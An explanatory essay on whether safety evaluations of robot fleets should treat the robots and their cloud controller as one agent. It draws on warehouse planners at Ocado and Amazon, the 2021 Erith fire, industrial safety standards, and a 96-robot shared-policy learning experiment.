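# Should Safety Evaluations Treat a Robot Fleet and Its Cloud Controller as One Agent?

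## Fleets, cloud controllers and the ways they could count as one agent

A robot fleet is a group of robots, vehicles or drones that one operator runs with shared software or support. Each machine, including its on-board computers, is a unit. Many fleets also depend on a cloud controller, which is the remote computers that direct, assist or update the units, together with the staff who work through those computers.

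Safety testing developed around single machines. Inspectors check whether a machine brakes in time and whether its arm stops on touching a person. This works well when everything that shapes the machine's behaviour is inside it, but less well when a hundred units run copies of one program, a distant computer picks their routes, or an overnight software change alters all of them. Evaluators then have to decide whether to treat the fleet as many agents or to treat the fleet and its cloud controller as one, where an agent is something that takes in observations and selects actions towards a goal. The choice affects which faults they can find.

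On the last day of August 2026, a woman out running in Chicago filmed a cluster of delivery robots on a sidewalk, and the video spread. CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026) reported residents' frustration at blocked footpaths. The operator, Coco, blamed a deployment error. According to ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), several robots had rerouted simultaneously as they left their station for the day. Any of these robots might have passed a test on its own, because the obstruction came from several of them rerouting at once. Coco's explanation doesn't say why they all rerouted together, and each possible cause calls for a different test. A central dispatcher may have sent out one bad route, each robot may have run the same route-planning program and responded identically to the same obstacle, or all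 of them may have received a faulty map before morning.

### What runs on the robot and what runs off it

Robot control can be divided by how long each task can wait. Ando's *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics* assigns collision avoidance and the emergency stop to computers inside the robot, which work in microseconds to tens of milliseconds and keep final authority over motion and stopping. A computer on the same site, known as the edge, has milliseconds to seconds to plan the next stretch of movement and to check a proposed action before the robot carries it out. The cloud handles long-range planning, simulation, and training on data from the whole fleet, which can take from seconds to days. In Ando's scheme, the cloud may propose plans but should have no direct authority over stopping.

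A robot's next action can be chosen partly in the cloud or entirely on the robot. The program that chooses it, called the policy, turns the robot's observations into actions. In recent robots the policy is often a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, and it can need more computing power than a robot can carry. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a system that Google DeepMind presented in March 2025, in which a large network in the cloud responded in under 160 milliseconds and a small decoder on the robot turned the response into motor commands. Going from a camera image to a batch of commands took about 250 milliseconds, but each batch held several commands, so the robot could still act on 50 a second. By July 2026 the company also had a model that fits on the robot itself, On-Device 2, which Parada (2026) presents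 in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* for places where a robot has to work without a network. Nobody could tell by looking at a robot which of these two arrangements it uses.

*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, states that in any remote arrangement, the total time for sensing, encoding, sending, computing, sending back, decoding and starting to move must be shorter than the deadline set by the physical process. Waiting time counts too, so computing in 5 milliseconds is no use if the image sat in a queue for 100. The monograph proposes a lease, in which the remote computer sends a short batch of actions with an expiry time. If no valid new batch arrives before then, the robot goes into a safe state that its designers fixed in advance. The innermost safety loop never depends on the network.

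Ando and *Physical AI* both give design advice. An evaluator still has to check whether a particular fleet follows it, because a robot may turn out to need a server to stop safely, even if the diagram shows it stopping on its own.

### Three ties between units

Units can share a policy, a single set of learned parameters that the operator copies to many units or runs for them on a server. They can have a live link, through which they receive decisions, computation or human help while working. They can also receive shared updates, which the operator makes centrally, often using data from all the units, and sends to many of them.

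None of these ties implies the others. Fifty robots running On-Device 2 in separate places, with no signal and no updates, have only a policy in common. Robots can also share a live link without sharing a policy. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a planning model that works out the steps of a task and leaves the movement to whatever lower-level model the robot has. Google tested it with a real action model, a simulated one, and a person controlling the robot remotely. The planner can also coordinate robots of different builds, such as a walking humanoid and a two-armed machine, so one remote planner could direct robots that have no motor software in common. A shared update can tie together robots that exchange no messages and run no common policy. If an operator sends the same new map overnight to three makes of robot with three unrelated control programs,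 a single wrong entry can put all of them in the wrong place the next morning.

Some fleets have all three ties. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), robots on the same task shared a policy that ran in the cloud, and training on their pooled experience kept updating it. Even there, individual robots could be running different versions at the same time. The shared policy of a learning fleet is then a set of slightly different versions, and a test result applies to the version tested.

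### Many decision-makers or one

Decision theory has a precise way of putting the difference between a group of agents and a single agent with many bodies. Suppose there are n units. Let oᵢ stand for everything that unit i has observed so far and aᵢ for its next action. If the units are separate agents, the probability of any combination of actions is a product:

P(a₁, …, aₙ | o₁, …, oₙ) = π₁(a₁ | o₁) × π₂(a₂ | o₂) × … × πₙ(aₙ | oₙ)

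Each factor contains the observations of one unit only. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) calls each πᵢ a local policy, a rule from one agent's own history of observations to its action. A central agent instead has one rule for everything:

P(a₁, …, aₙ | o₁, …, oₙ) = π(a₁, …, aₙ | o₁, …, oₙ)

This rule need not split into separate rules for each unit, so what unit 1 does may depend on what unit 7's camera has just recorded. A central agent can imitate any set of separate agents, but separate agents can't always imitate a central one.

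Suppose two identical robots arrive from opposite sides at a door wide enough for only one, and each robot's view is the mirror image of the other's. A central controller sends one through and holds the other back, and succeeds every time. If the robots instead run the same policy with no link between them, each advances with the same probability p. Exactly one advances with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. If the policy is deterministic, both robots always do the same thing, so they either collide or wait forever.

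Two robots can coordinate through a simple convention, such as letting the one with the lower serial number go first. As long as each robot can read both numbers, the pair succeeds every time with no messages and no controller. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (2013) describes the underlying coordination problem, in which agents can work out which joint actions are best but still have to settle on the same one when several are equally good. Smooth teamwork is therefore poor evidence of a central decision-maker, since designers can also produce it by installing a rule beforehand.

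The framework behind that work is the multiagent Markov decision process, which Craig Boutilier introduced in 1996. Its agents share a goal, and each observes the full state of the world. *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks* (2022) points out that such a process is an ordinary one-agent decision problem with the choice of actions divided among several agents. A designer can compute the best joint action for every state and give each agent its part. The agents' actions stay coordinated because they all observe the same state.

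Real robots observe only their own surroundings, so they have to communicate. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) proves that when communication is perfect and carries no penalty, a team does at least as well when every member broadcasts all its observations as when some members withhold theirs. Each member can still reconstruct what it would have known with less sharing and act exactly as before. With full sharing, all members hold the same record at every moment, and a rule that maps this record to a joint action is the policy of a single agent with all the sensors and motors. The team and that agent therefore behave identically and earn the same expected reward.

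Communication also makes planning easier. Without it, deciding whether a good enough set of policies exists is NEXP-complete, so provably no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem. Free communication makes the problem PSPACE-complete, as hard as planning for a single agent that observes only part of its world. Operators therefore have a mathematical reason to centralise, in addition to convenience.

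The proof assumes that messages arrive instantly, without errors and without any penalty for sending them. If messages instead take k time steps, each unit acts on its own record up to the present but on the other units' records only up to k steps ago. The last k steps of each record are private, so the fleet is back to separate policies for that period. For example, when one unit sees a pedestrian step off the kerb, its report reaches the other units k steps later.

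*A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) formally models what happens when units lose contact with the central controller. The central policy chooses actions for the units in contact, while each unit out of contact follows a local policy that uses its own memory, including whatever it last received. Some units can be in contact while others are not, and which ones are in contact changes from step to step. Under this model, whether the fleet counts as one agent depends on which units are connected at the time. A fleet of forty could go from one decision-maker to forty within a minute, and the handover between the two conditions deserves its own test.

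How much delay a robot can tolerate has to be measured. In *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) fed old camera frames to several policies in simulated manipulation tasks. One policy, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 93.4% to 98.6% of trials with current frames, depending on the group of tasks, but in only 3.6% to 26.2% with random delays of up to ten steps. It had not been prepared for delay, so this drop is close to a worst case. The team's own design succeeded in 83.2% to 94.4% of trials under the same delays. It uses a large network in the cloud to supply slowly changing information about the task, and a small network on the robot to combine the latest available message with the current camera view. On a real arm with an extra second of round-trip delay, it still completed most attempts,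 though there were only ten trials per condition.

Peng and colleagues enabled the robot to cope with a slow cloud by moving part of the decision onto the robot. This weakens the case for calling the cloud the fleet's only decision-maker, and the case weakens further as a fleet gets better at coping with a bad network.

### Copies that never communicate

Now cut the links altogether and leave only the shared policy. The formula becomes a product again, with the same parameters θ in every factor:

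P(a₁, …, aₙ | o₁, …, oₙ) = πθ(a₁ | o₁) × … × πθ(aₙ | oₙ)

No unit's action depends on what another unit observes, so by the formal test these are n decision-makers. But the evaluator can't treat their errors as independent, because θ may contain unknown flaws, and a flaw that shows up in one copy is present in all of them.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a policy has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that makes a robot fail in low winter sun, and that a hundred robots meet low sun on the same morning. If a separate team had written each robot's program, each with an independent 1% chance of such a flaw, the expected number of failures would be one. The chance of at least one failure would be about 63%, and the chance of all hundred failing would be 0.01 to the hundredth power, or effectively zero. If all hundred robots run the same program, the expected number of failures is still one,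 but there is a 99% chance that none fail and a 1% chance that they all do. The standard deviation of the number of failures rises from about 1 to about 10. Most tests of single robots measure the failure rate per robot, which is the same in both cases.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault or event makes many units fail together. Real fleets fall somewhere between the two extremes in the example. Sensors and grippers wear differently from robot to robot, so a flaw may make only some copies fail. Timing matters at least as much. If the units meet the triggering situation on different days, the flaw causes similar accidents one after another, and the operator may have time to correct it after the first. If something triggers the flaw everywhere at once, the operator has no time to correct it between accidents. Sharing also has advantages, because what engineers learn from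 one robot applies to the rest and one correction repairs them all.

### Four questions inside one phrase

Whether a fleet is one agent can be a question about who makes the decisions, which parts fail together, which parts learn together, or who is responsible for the result. The same fleet can count as one agent in some of these senses but not others.

Designers of robot systems disagree about which part of the system should make decisions. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each robot remain one agent, with its own rules and its own authority to recover from failure, and that the fleet be a federation of such agents. In the paper's example, one robot carries a package and another opens a secured door. The second robot checks the request against its own rules and may refuse it; if it opens the door, it acts under its own authority. The aim is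 that, after an incident, a supervisor can establish that the second robot opened the door. In the paper's experiments, this design kept failures and recovery more local than designs that split each robot into several internal agents, but that comparison has little bearing on a fleet under tight central control. *Distributed Agent System* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for industrial machines, in which the cloud does global planning but the machines, the site computers and the cloud all make their own decisions, without central dispatch. The presence of a cloud layer therefore doesn't show who makes the decisions.

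*Physical AI* more readily treats an installation as one large agent. The installation qualifies if it has its own objective, authority over the necessary equipment, and measured results that change what it does next. A sensor network or a fixed sequence of commands doesn't qualify. Such an agent may contain smaller agents and depend on human help, provided that the division of responsibility is explicit. In the monograph's best example, a mobile robot carried samples between laboratory stations in a search for a photocatalyst. The robot carried the vials, but the search was the joint work of the robot, the stations and the software that selected the experiments. The agent's boundary therefore depends on the outcome one wants to explain, which seems to be the most useful idea in the debate. The robot is the right unit for a question about braking distance, but probably not for one about a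 blocked sidewalk.

Robots can fail together because they depend on the same thing, even if they share no decision-maker. Robots from rival companies that rely on the same mobile network can all lose their live links in the same minute, but nobody would call them one agent.

When a fleet trains on pooled experience, what happens to one robot can later change how other robots behave, even if they never encountered the same situation. A test report on such a fleet can therefore go out of date even if nobody touches the tested robot.

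Which people or companies are responsible for the result depends more on law and contracts than on the system's architecture. An employer can be liable for the conduct of a hundred drivers who each make their own decisions. Similarly, a single company might be responsible for a fleet of robots that decide separately. Conversely, a manufacturer, a software supplier, a network operator and a remote support desk may each bear part of the responsibility for a single decision-making system.

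### What each kind of evaluation examines

Unit testing examines one physical robot. Testers measure how far it travels before it stops, how hard it presses, how often it completes a task, and what it does when a sensor fails. This is the best way to find faults in the body and in the on-board safety loop. The results apply to other units only as far as those units resemble the tested one. The tests are also usually run with a working network and without a crowd of identical robots nearby.

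In type approval, an authority examines a design by studying documents and sample units. Once it accepts the type, the manufacturer may build units to that design without a full test of each one. The method relies on copies being alike, which seems to suit a shared policy, since copies of software differ less than physical parts such as brake discs. But a shared update can change the product after the authority has accepted it, and a live link makes its behaviour depend on equipment and staff outside the approved machine.

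System-level evaluation examines the working service: the units, the network, the servers, the support staff and the procedure for updates. Evaluators may delay messages, cut links, or send a faulty update to a trial group and watch how far the effects spread. They often set out the results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Ando wants robotics to move in this direction, from judging the model to judging the whole closed loop, with measures such as missed deadlines and behaviour under lost data packets. Such an evaluation can still cover too little of the system. An evaluator could collect those timing measures with a single robot connected to its cloud and learn nothing about what happens when several leave the station together. Testing a whole fleet costs more and is harder to repeat, and it can take a long time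 to find which part caused a failure.

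## Warehouse robots directed by one traffic controller

In some warehouses, one program assigns every job and plans every route, which is about as close as a working fleet comes to being a single agent. The British online grocer Ocado built such a warehouse at Erith in London, where robots run on rails above stacks of grocery bins. Ingenia's *Hives of activity*, from 2020, describes two grids there, each the size of three football pitches with more than 1,700 identical robots. Paul Clarke, then Ocado's chief technology officer, told the magazine that the company could never reach the throughput it needed if the robots were autonomous and had to avoid one another. Instead, the controller contacts every robot ten times a second and plans many moves ahead. Ocado Group (2026) reports that it now has more than 17,000 robots across its warehouses and that its software can change a robot's mission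 mid-journey.

Amazon leaves more decisions to the robot. Its Hercules model carries pods (movable shelves of stock) to the staff who pick items from them. According to Amazon, Hercules makes some decisions about its own movement but takes overall direction from central planning software. Its forward-facing 3D camera lets it tell people from pods and other robots.

### How a planner shares out the floor

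The planner first selects what to fetch. *Algorithm for Robotic Picking in Amazon Fulfillment Centers* (2023) describes an algorithm for this step at Amazon. It selects which units of stock, on which pods, will fill each order.

*DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, represents the warehouse floor as a set of points a robot can occupy, connected by the moves the layout permits. A central coordinator tells each robot to pick up an object at one point and unload it at another. A planner can use reservations to keep two robots off the same point. In one of the paper's simulations, the robots take turns reserving the points they need for their next move, and a robot waits if any of those points is already taken.

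On a hypothetical warehouse floor, robots move one cell per time step. Robot A is just west of a junction and heading east, while robot B is just south of it and heading north. Both are set to enter the junction cell at step 1.

| Time step | Robot A | Robot B | Who holds the junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | West of the junction | South of the junction | Nobody; the planner reserves it for A |
| 1 | In the junction | Waits | A |
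| 2 | East of the junction | In the junction | B |
| 3 | One cell further east | North of the junction | Nobody |

Whichever robot goes first, the other loses one step. As with the two robots at the narrow door, a fixed rule would also prevent the collision, but the planner can use information about both tasks to choose which robot waits. If A is bringing a pod to a worker who has nothing else to pick, and B is returning a pod to storage, the planner can make B wait. Neither robot could determine from its own sensors which should wait.

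If A breaks down in the junction, it never releases the cell, so B never gets clearance to enter. Ocado's robots follow a similar procedure, which Ingenia gives as the reason they don't collide even when one stops unexpectedly. But the procedure prevents collisions only if the controller's record of occupied cells is correct. If A's wheels slip and it reports leaving the junction while part of it is still there, the controller will clear B to enter, and B could hit A. B would still pass any test of whether it obeys the controller's instructions.

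Planners also need to limit computing time. Supply Chain Dive reported on a method from the University of Southern California and Amazon Robotics that guarantees collision-free paths only for the first few time steps, then plans again. Suppose the guarantee covers five steps, and two robots enter opposite ends of an aisle 20 cells long and one robot wide. In five steps they move only ten cells closer together, so the first plan contains no conflict. By the time a conflict appears, each robot is about five cells in and one has to back out. One-way aisles would prevent this jam, but an evaluator would need at least two robots and the real planner to discover it.

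*Lazy gas, hot gas, and a thousand robots* (Khan, November 2026) describes a newer approach at Amazon that treats the movement of many robots as an optimal-transport problem, the problem of finding the most efficient way to turn one arrangement of a mass into another. A mathematical approximation called a Schrödinger bridge makes near-optimal routing possible at the scale of a fulfilment centre. A planner that minimises total time across the fleet may send one robot on a long detour because this saves more time elsewhere. An evaluator who scores the robots one at a time would see that detour as a mistake.

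### What DeepFleet forecasts

DeepFleet is a set of four neural networks that Amazon trained on the positions, goals and interactions of robots in its warehouses. Each network takes the recent movements on a floor and predicts what the robots will do next. Amazon could in principle simulate the robots instead, because it knows what algorithms they run. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* explains that simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time would take too much computing, since planning already uses all the time available. Simulation is easier for a safety evaluator, because a search for faults before deployment doesn't have to run faster than real time.

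The researchers tested the networks on seven days of traffic from seven floors that they had kept out of the training data. Each network predicted the robots' movements 60 seconds ahead. The best network had an average position error of 8.7 metres, even after the predicted and real paths were aligned in time, and its estimate of the share of travel time lost to congestion was off by 3.4%. The worst network, which treated the floor as an image, had a position error of 25 metres and a congestion error of 187%. An error of 8.7 metres is too large for the forecast to be used to prevent two robots from entering the same cell, but it may be small enough for predicting where a jam will form.

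The best network processed each robot separately, together with the 30 nearest robots and the nearest objects and floor points. It did better than networks that gave every robot a view of the whole floor, although the networks also differed in size and training data. Its input included each robot's goal, which the central coordinator had already chosen, so the result is not clear evidence that the robots decide locally.

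Amazon's accounts differ on whether DeepFleet controls robots. In June 2025, Amazon announced that DeepFleet would coordinate the fleet's movement and improve travel time by 10%. Amazon Science wrote that it could already help assign tasks and route robots around congestion, with a 10% gain in efficiency. But the same article later describes forecasting congestion as the initial use and assigning tasks to robots as a longer-term goal. The technical paper contains no measurement of the 10% gain and describes warehouse applications as still under development. On this evidence, DeepFleet looks more like a forecasting tool that informs a planner than a controller. As long as a separate reservation system keeps the robots apart, a bad forecast should cause delays rather than collisions.

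### The fire at Erith

On the afternoon of 16 July 2021, a fire started on the Erith grid. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributes it to a collision of three robots and puts the damage at less than 1% of the grid. Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado's Erith CFC* (2021) reports that around 800 staff left the building before the fire brigade arrived, and that the brigade sent 15 engines and about 100 firefighters. They had the fire under control at 2.17 the next morning, according to The Independent's *Major fire breaks out at Ocado warehouse after three robots collide*. Nobody was hurt, and the site was operating again two days after the fire started.

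The statement doesn't explain why the robots collided or how a collision started a fire. The day after the fire, the fire brigade had said the cause was unclear, and neither it nor Ocado appears to have published an investigation report. More is public about an earlier fire that destroyed Ocado's Andover warehouse in 2019. BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault* reported that investigators traced it to a battery charging unit, where a fault set fire to one robot's plastic lid. Testing one robot with one charger might have revealed that hazard.

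Whether the robots and controller at Erith needed to be tested together depends on the cause of the collision, which is unknown. A test of a single robot might have caught a faulty wheel or brake, but no number of such tests would have shown that the controller could clear two robots into the same square. A late or lost message is a third possible cause, and engineers would have to look for it with the radio network under its normal load. All three robots may have collided at once, or the third may have run into two that had already crashed, in which case the controller was too slow to close the squares around them.

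Three months before the fire, CNN (2021) reported that Ocado's robots passed within five millimetres of each other, and an Ocado executive compared their movements to a game of chicken. Ingenia reports that the Erith robots pass one another at 8 metres a second. BBC's *The Ocado robot swarms that pack your shopping* gives a top speed of 4 metres a second on a grid its reporter visited, so Ingenia's figure may be the combined speed of two robots moving in opposite directions. Even at 4 metres a second, a robot travels 40 centimetres between messages from the controller. The BBC's reporter heard that crashes were rare but noticed some crumpled barriers.

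The fire is a separate question from the collision. An engineer could crush or strike a single robot to learn whether it ignites, and this test would be worth doing whatever caused the crash. How far the flames spread depends on the bins, the grid and the sprinklers. Ocado Group credits its fire-containment measures, many of which it introduced after a safety review in 2019, with keeping the Erith fire small.

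Ocado was already testing at the level of the fleet, using a digital twin of its Erith warehouse. In this simulated copy, engineers tried out new algorithms and checked production software before deployment. This is the right kind of test for catching a planner that sends robots into each other's way, but it would miss a slipping wheel or a burning battery unless the simulation included those faults.

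### Robot, installation and user in the standards

The American standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08, divides the safety work among three parties. Part 1 is for the manufacturer, who must design a robot with acceptable risk in a stated operating environment and pass safety information to whoever installs it. It dates from 2020, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists a 2026 reaffirmation with no technical changes. Part 2, from 2023, is for the integrator, the firm that adapts robots to a site. RoboticsTomorrow's *ANSI/A3 R15.08-2 Safety Standard for Industrial Mobile Robot Systems and Applications* (2023) says Part 2 covers integrating, configuring and customising a robot or a fleet. Part 3 is for the company that uses the robots. It was published in April 2026 by A3, the trade association that develops the standard, and gives guidance on assessing risk and managing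 changes to the robots' application and surroundings (A3, 2026).

Part 2 sets separate requirements for fleets, meaning groups of robots that operate as one system. This is sensible because a manufacturer can't know how many robots a customer will buy or how wide the aisles will be. However, the public descriptions of the three parts don't set out a test for the planning software. The division of labour also becomes awkward when a supplier updates the planner from its own servers. Part 3 gives the user guidance on managing change, but the user may not have made the change and may not know what it altered.

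ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks. A safety analysis from Amazon Robotics cites the standard for stopping, slowing down and keeping a backup when a sensor fails. An inspector can examine all three functions on one vehicle. The analysis doesn't link the standard to any requirement on fleet software, but it cites the standard only for the functions it needs.

### A hazard analysis that starts from losses

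That analysis comes from *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), a presentation to a workshop at MIT in March 2026. Gianpiero Negri, who heads a robotics safety group at Amazon Robotics, argues that older safety standards are based on the assumption that engineers can specify a machine's behaviour in advance, list its faults and validate it once. He thinks none of these assumptions holds for a million robots with learned perception.

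The method is system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the controllers and the commands that pass between them, and identify how each command could be unsafe, for instance by never arriving, arriving too late or lasting too long. Finally, they look for circumstances that could produce each unsafe command, including ones in which no component fails.

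Negri applies this to a warehouse robot that travels at up to 2 metres a second among people. In one scenario, an operator runs 50 robots in a system designed for 20, and the robot's response delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds. At full speed, it travels 36 centimetres before reacting, up from about 4. Negri requires a stop command within 100 milliseconds in 95% of cases and within 150 in all cases. Every component works, so testing one robot on a quiet floor would reveal no fault. In another scenario, a passing robot blocks its neighbour's laser scanner for 67 milliseconds as a person steps into the blind spot.

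These are scenarios for analysis, and Negri doesn't present them as real accidents. Negri also doesn't make clear in the presentation how extra robots would slow each robot's onboard computer. The cause might be more moving objects in view or a crowded radio channel.

The analysis assumes that each robot has its own computer and doesn't depend on the cloud for safety, as Ando and *Physical AI* advise. The robot still relies on messages, however. In one of Negri's scenarios, radio interference blocks an emergency-stop command and the robot carries on, because nothing requires it to confirm receipt. Negri proposes that the robot acknowledge each safety command within 10 milliseconds, and that the command be resent up to three times if it doesn't. A new supervisor program would also watch for unfamiliar inputs, failing sensors and growing delays, and slow the robot down before an emergency stop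 is needed.

Negri's control diagram leaves out the fleet manager, surprisingly for an analysis of whole-system behaviour. It includes a human operator, a robot's navigation software and the robot's body, and the revised version adds the supervisor. Integration with the fleet manager is planned for 2026 and 2027. The analysis therefore treats the fleet's effects as disturbances to one robot, and nobody has yet examined how the planner's own commands could be unsafe. The planned trials will also miss some fleet effects at first, because a 30-day pilot with ten robots can't reproduce a delay that appears at 50. The later trial with 120 robots might, if enough of them work close together.

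### Can certified stopping keep the planner outside the safety boundary?

There is a good argument for leaving the planner out of the safety evaluation. If every robot can detect a person and stop in time, whatever route it receives, a bad route can at worst make it stop. An inspector can certify the stopping function once, on a sample robot. Engineers can then change the planner every week, or replace it with a neural network that nobody fully understands, without a new safety certificate. The alternative is to certify a large, constantly changing program that directs thousands of machines, and it is far from obvious how to do this well.

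The argument mostly works for people on foot among slow robots, but the planner still affects how often robots have to stop for them. If n robots each have to stop for a person d times a day, and stopping fails with probability q, the expected number of failures per day is n × d × q. With 1,000 robots, one stop per robot per day, and a failure probability of one in 100,000, the warehouse can expect one failure every 100 days. If a new planner sends robots through busier aisles and raises the number of stops to ten per robot per day, the warehouse can expect one every ten days, even though the certified stopping function hasn't changed.

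These figures are invented, but real stopping functions have limits too. Negri's target for detecting hazards is at least 98% coverage over 50,000 test scenarios, which allows up to 1,000 misses. Test scenarios are probably harder than ordinary encounters, so this is not an accident rate. But because a stopping function can miss hazards, a planner that keeps robots away from people also contributes to safety.

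On a dense grid like Ocado's, robots cannot rely mainly on their own sensors to avoid each other. A robot moving at 4 metres a second needs 1.6 metres to stop, even if it brakes hard, at 5 metres per second squared. Robots routinely pass within millimetres of each other, so traffic would stop if each one braked whenever another came within 1.6 metres. On-board sensors would have to distinguish planned near misses from unplanned ones. Collision avoidance therefore has to depend largely on the controller's clearances, and an evaluation that excludes the controller omits the main protection against collisions between robots.

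A stopped robot can also be a hazard. Negri lists being "unable to move" and entering a restricted zone as a combined hazard, and links it to injury, damage and downtime. A robot can stop correctly and still block an escape route, and one that stops beside a fire may need to leave. When many robots stop together, staff may have to walk onto the floor to free them, which puts people where the designers expected only machines. On these floors, the planner usually has to decide which robots move first and where they go.

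The boundary also depends on who can change the stopping function. Bogle and Corpuz (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems*, describe how the humanoid-robot company Agility Robotics runs its fleets. One cloud platform assigns work to the robots. A second manages devices, including robots, chargers and safety systems, and must be able to send out software, settings, models and calibrations over the air. Bogle and Corpuz don't specify which of these go to the safety systems. If the updates sent there include the calibration of the sensor that triggers a stop, one wrong value could weaken the certified stopping function on every robot.

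## Ninety-six robots learning one shared policy

Engineers write most software updates, but a fleet can also produce its own from its robots' work. In October 2026, researchers at Tsinghua University, the robot maker AgiBot and the company Infinigence AI published *Learning from Fleet Experience*, which describes an experiment in which up to 96 two-armed robots pooled their successes and failures to improve a shared policy. The robots worked at tables, where they arranged flowers, folded T-shirts, charged a phone, assembled a stool, and packed a phone and its accessories into a box. Each task had its own shared policy, and only phone packing used all 96 robots.

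孙, 张 and colleagues (2026), in *百台机器人如何“向同伴学习”？*, a Xinhua interview feature, describe the work as validation of a prototype. The robot used in the experiment, AgiBot's G2, is already in commercial use. Gasgoo's *AgiBot's 15,000th Embodied Robot Officially Rolls Off Production Line* (2026) reports that AgiBot delivered its 15,000th robot, a G2, to a factory in June. The same customer had begun testing the G2 at its Nanchang plant in December 2025 and had since put it on the production line.

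### From a failed attempt to a new version

Before the shared learning began, the team trained a general vision-language-action model on human demonstrations for each task. People then watched the robots work and took over when one was going wrong, and the team trained the model on those corrections. The average success rate was 36.3% after the demonstrations and 81.0% after the corrections. From then on, the policy learned to imitate only actions from the robots' own successful attempts.

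During an attempt, a robot sends three camera images and the positions of its joints and grippers to the cloud. The cloud returns a batch of 30 actions, enough for one second of movement. When the attempt ends, an operator marks it as a success or a failure and resets the table. Successful attempts go into a store of actions to imitate. The software never imitates the actions in a failed attempt, but it uses the failure to identify which part of the task needs more practice.

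To do this, it takes a clip of up to three seconds from the failed attempt, ending a third of a second before the recorded end because the last frames may show only what happened after the mistake. It turns each frame into numbers that describe the images and the robot's posture. In every stored success, it then finds the stretch most similar to the clip, even if the successful robot took up to twice as long to make the same movements. It keeps the ten closest stretches and adds a second of movement at each end. In one of the team's examples, a robot kept adjusting the angle of the box lid until the lid toppled over, and the search returned three successful attempts at the same step.

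Training then favours the retrieved stretches. Each stored batch of actions has a priority w, and every retrieval changes it:

w(new) = 0.88 × w(old) + share of the batch that lies inside a retrieved stretch

The software picks batches for training with probability proportional to their priority, w. A new batch starts at 0.5. If the software retrieves the whole batch after a failure, w rises to 0.88 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.44. If it retrieves other stretches after the next ten failures, w falls to about 0.40. If it retrieves the whole batch after every failure, w approaches 1/(1 − 0.88), or about 8.3. Training therefore concentrates on the steps at which the robots currently fail. In a phone-packing test with 16 robots, the policy reached 86.7% success with this retrieval and 64.2% without it.

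After every 500 training steps, the new version of the policy goes to the cloud servers that choose the robots' actions. Nothing on the robots has to change, so someone inspecting their on-board software could miss the update.

### How much human work each fleet needed

In earlier fleets, people had to keep supplying actions throughout learning. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defined a fleet as a set of independent robots that run the same policy in parallel, unlike a swarm, whose members coordinate. It studied how a few people should divide their time among many robots that sometimes need help. In simulation, 100 robots shared ten trained programs that stood in for human supervisors. In a physical test, two people helped four robot arms over the internet. The rule for assigning helpers used every robot's state, so whether one robot got help depended on how badly the others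 were doing. Sharing human helpers can therefore link robots that otherwise act separately.

Two systems from AgiBot followed. *SOP* (2026) describes ten robots that learned to restock shop shelves, fold laundry and assemble boxes in three-hour runs, while people took over whenever a robot was about to fail. In a separate test on restocking, the policy took 174 minutes to reach 80% success with one robot and 72 minutes with four. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 16 robots on eight tasks. The policy learned from the robots' own successes and failures, but people still stepped in when needed. Preparation took about 337 hours of demonstrations and 188 hours of "play", in which people explored ways for the robot to fail.

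In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, people stopped supplying actions once the shared learning began, but they still labelled every attempt, reset every table and watched for danger. In the longest run the paper describes, the operators together handled 9,834 attempts, about 24 a minute. This work needs less skill than guiding a robot by hand, but it grows with the fleet.

### One cloud for the whole fleet

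Six shared servers with 48 graphics processors trained the policy and chose the robots' actions, and a single dedicated link connected them to the robots. Any server that was choosing actions could answer any robot. It ran the policy when it had a full batch of requests or when the oldest request had waited for a set time, so one stopped robot didn't hold up the rest.

More than 95% of operations that sent observations to the cloud finished within 20 milliseconds. Most operations that returned actions took 200 to 250 milliseconds, which may include waiting for the computation. An arm moving at 1 metre a second travels 20 to 25 centimetres in that time. This delay is acceptable for packing a phone but too long for an emergency stop.

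Each robot also had its own control process, called a worker. When a worker crashed or stopped responding, the system shut it down, discarded the unfinished attempt and started a new worker for the same robot at the same table. The cloud might still be computing actions for the old worker, and the arm might have moved by the time they arrived, so the robot would be acting on an outdated view of the scene. To prevent this, every reply carried the identity of the worker that requested it, and a new worker discarded replies meant for the old one. A test of one robot with an uninterrupted connection would never exercise this check.

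The 96-robot run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30, with an hour's break for lunch. The team recorded 30 incidents on 22 robots, and 19 of the incidents began with a computing or network fault. Grouping incidents that began within two minutes of each other gives 19 events, or one every 22 minutes. The fleet lost 8.3 of its roughly 660 robot-hours to these events, or 1.3%. After a typical event, it completed 99% as many attempts in the next ten minutes as in the ten minutes before. The team also estimated from the logs that the fleet would have collected only a third as many attempts if every robot had been forced to wait for the slowest one before each update.

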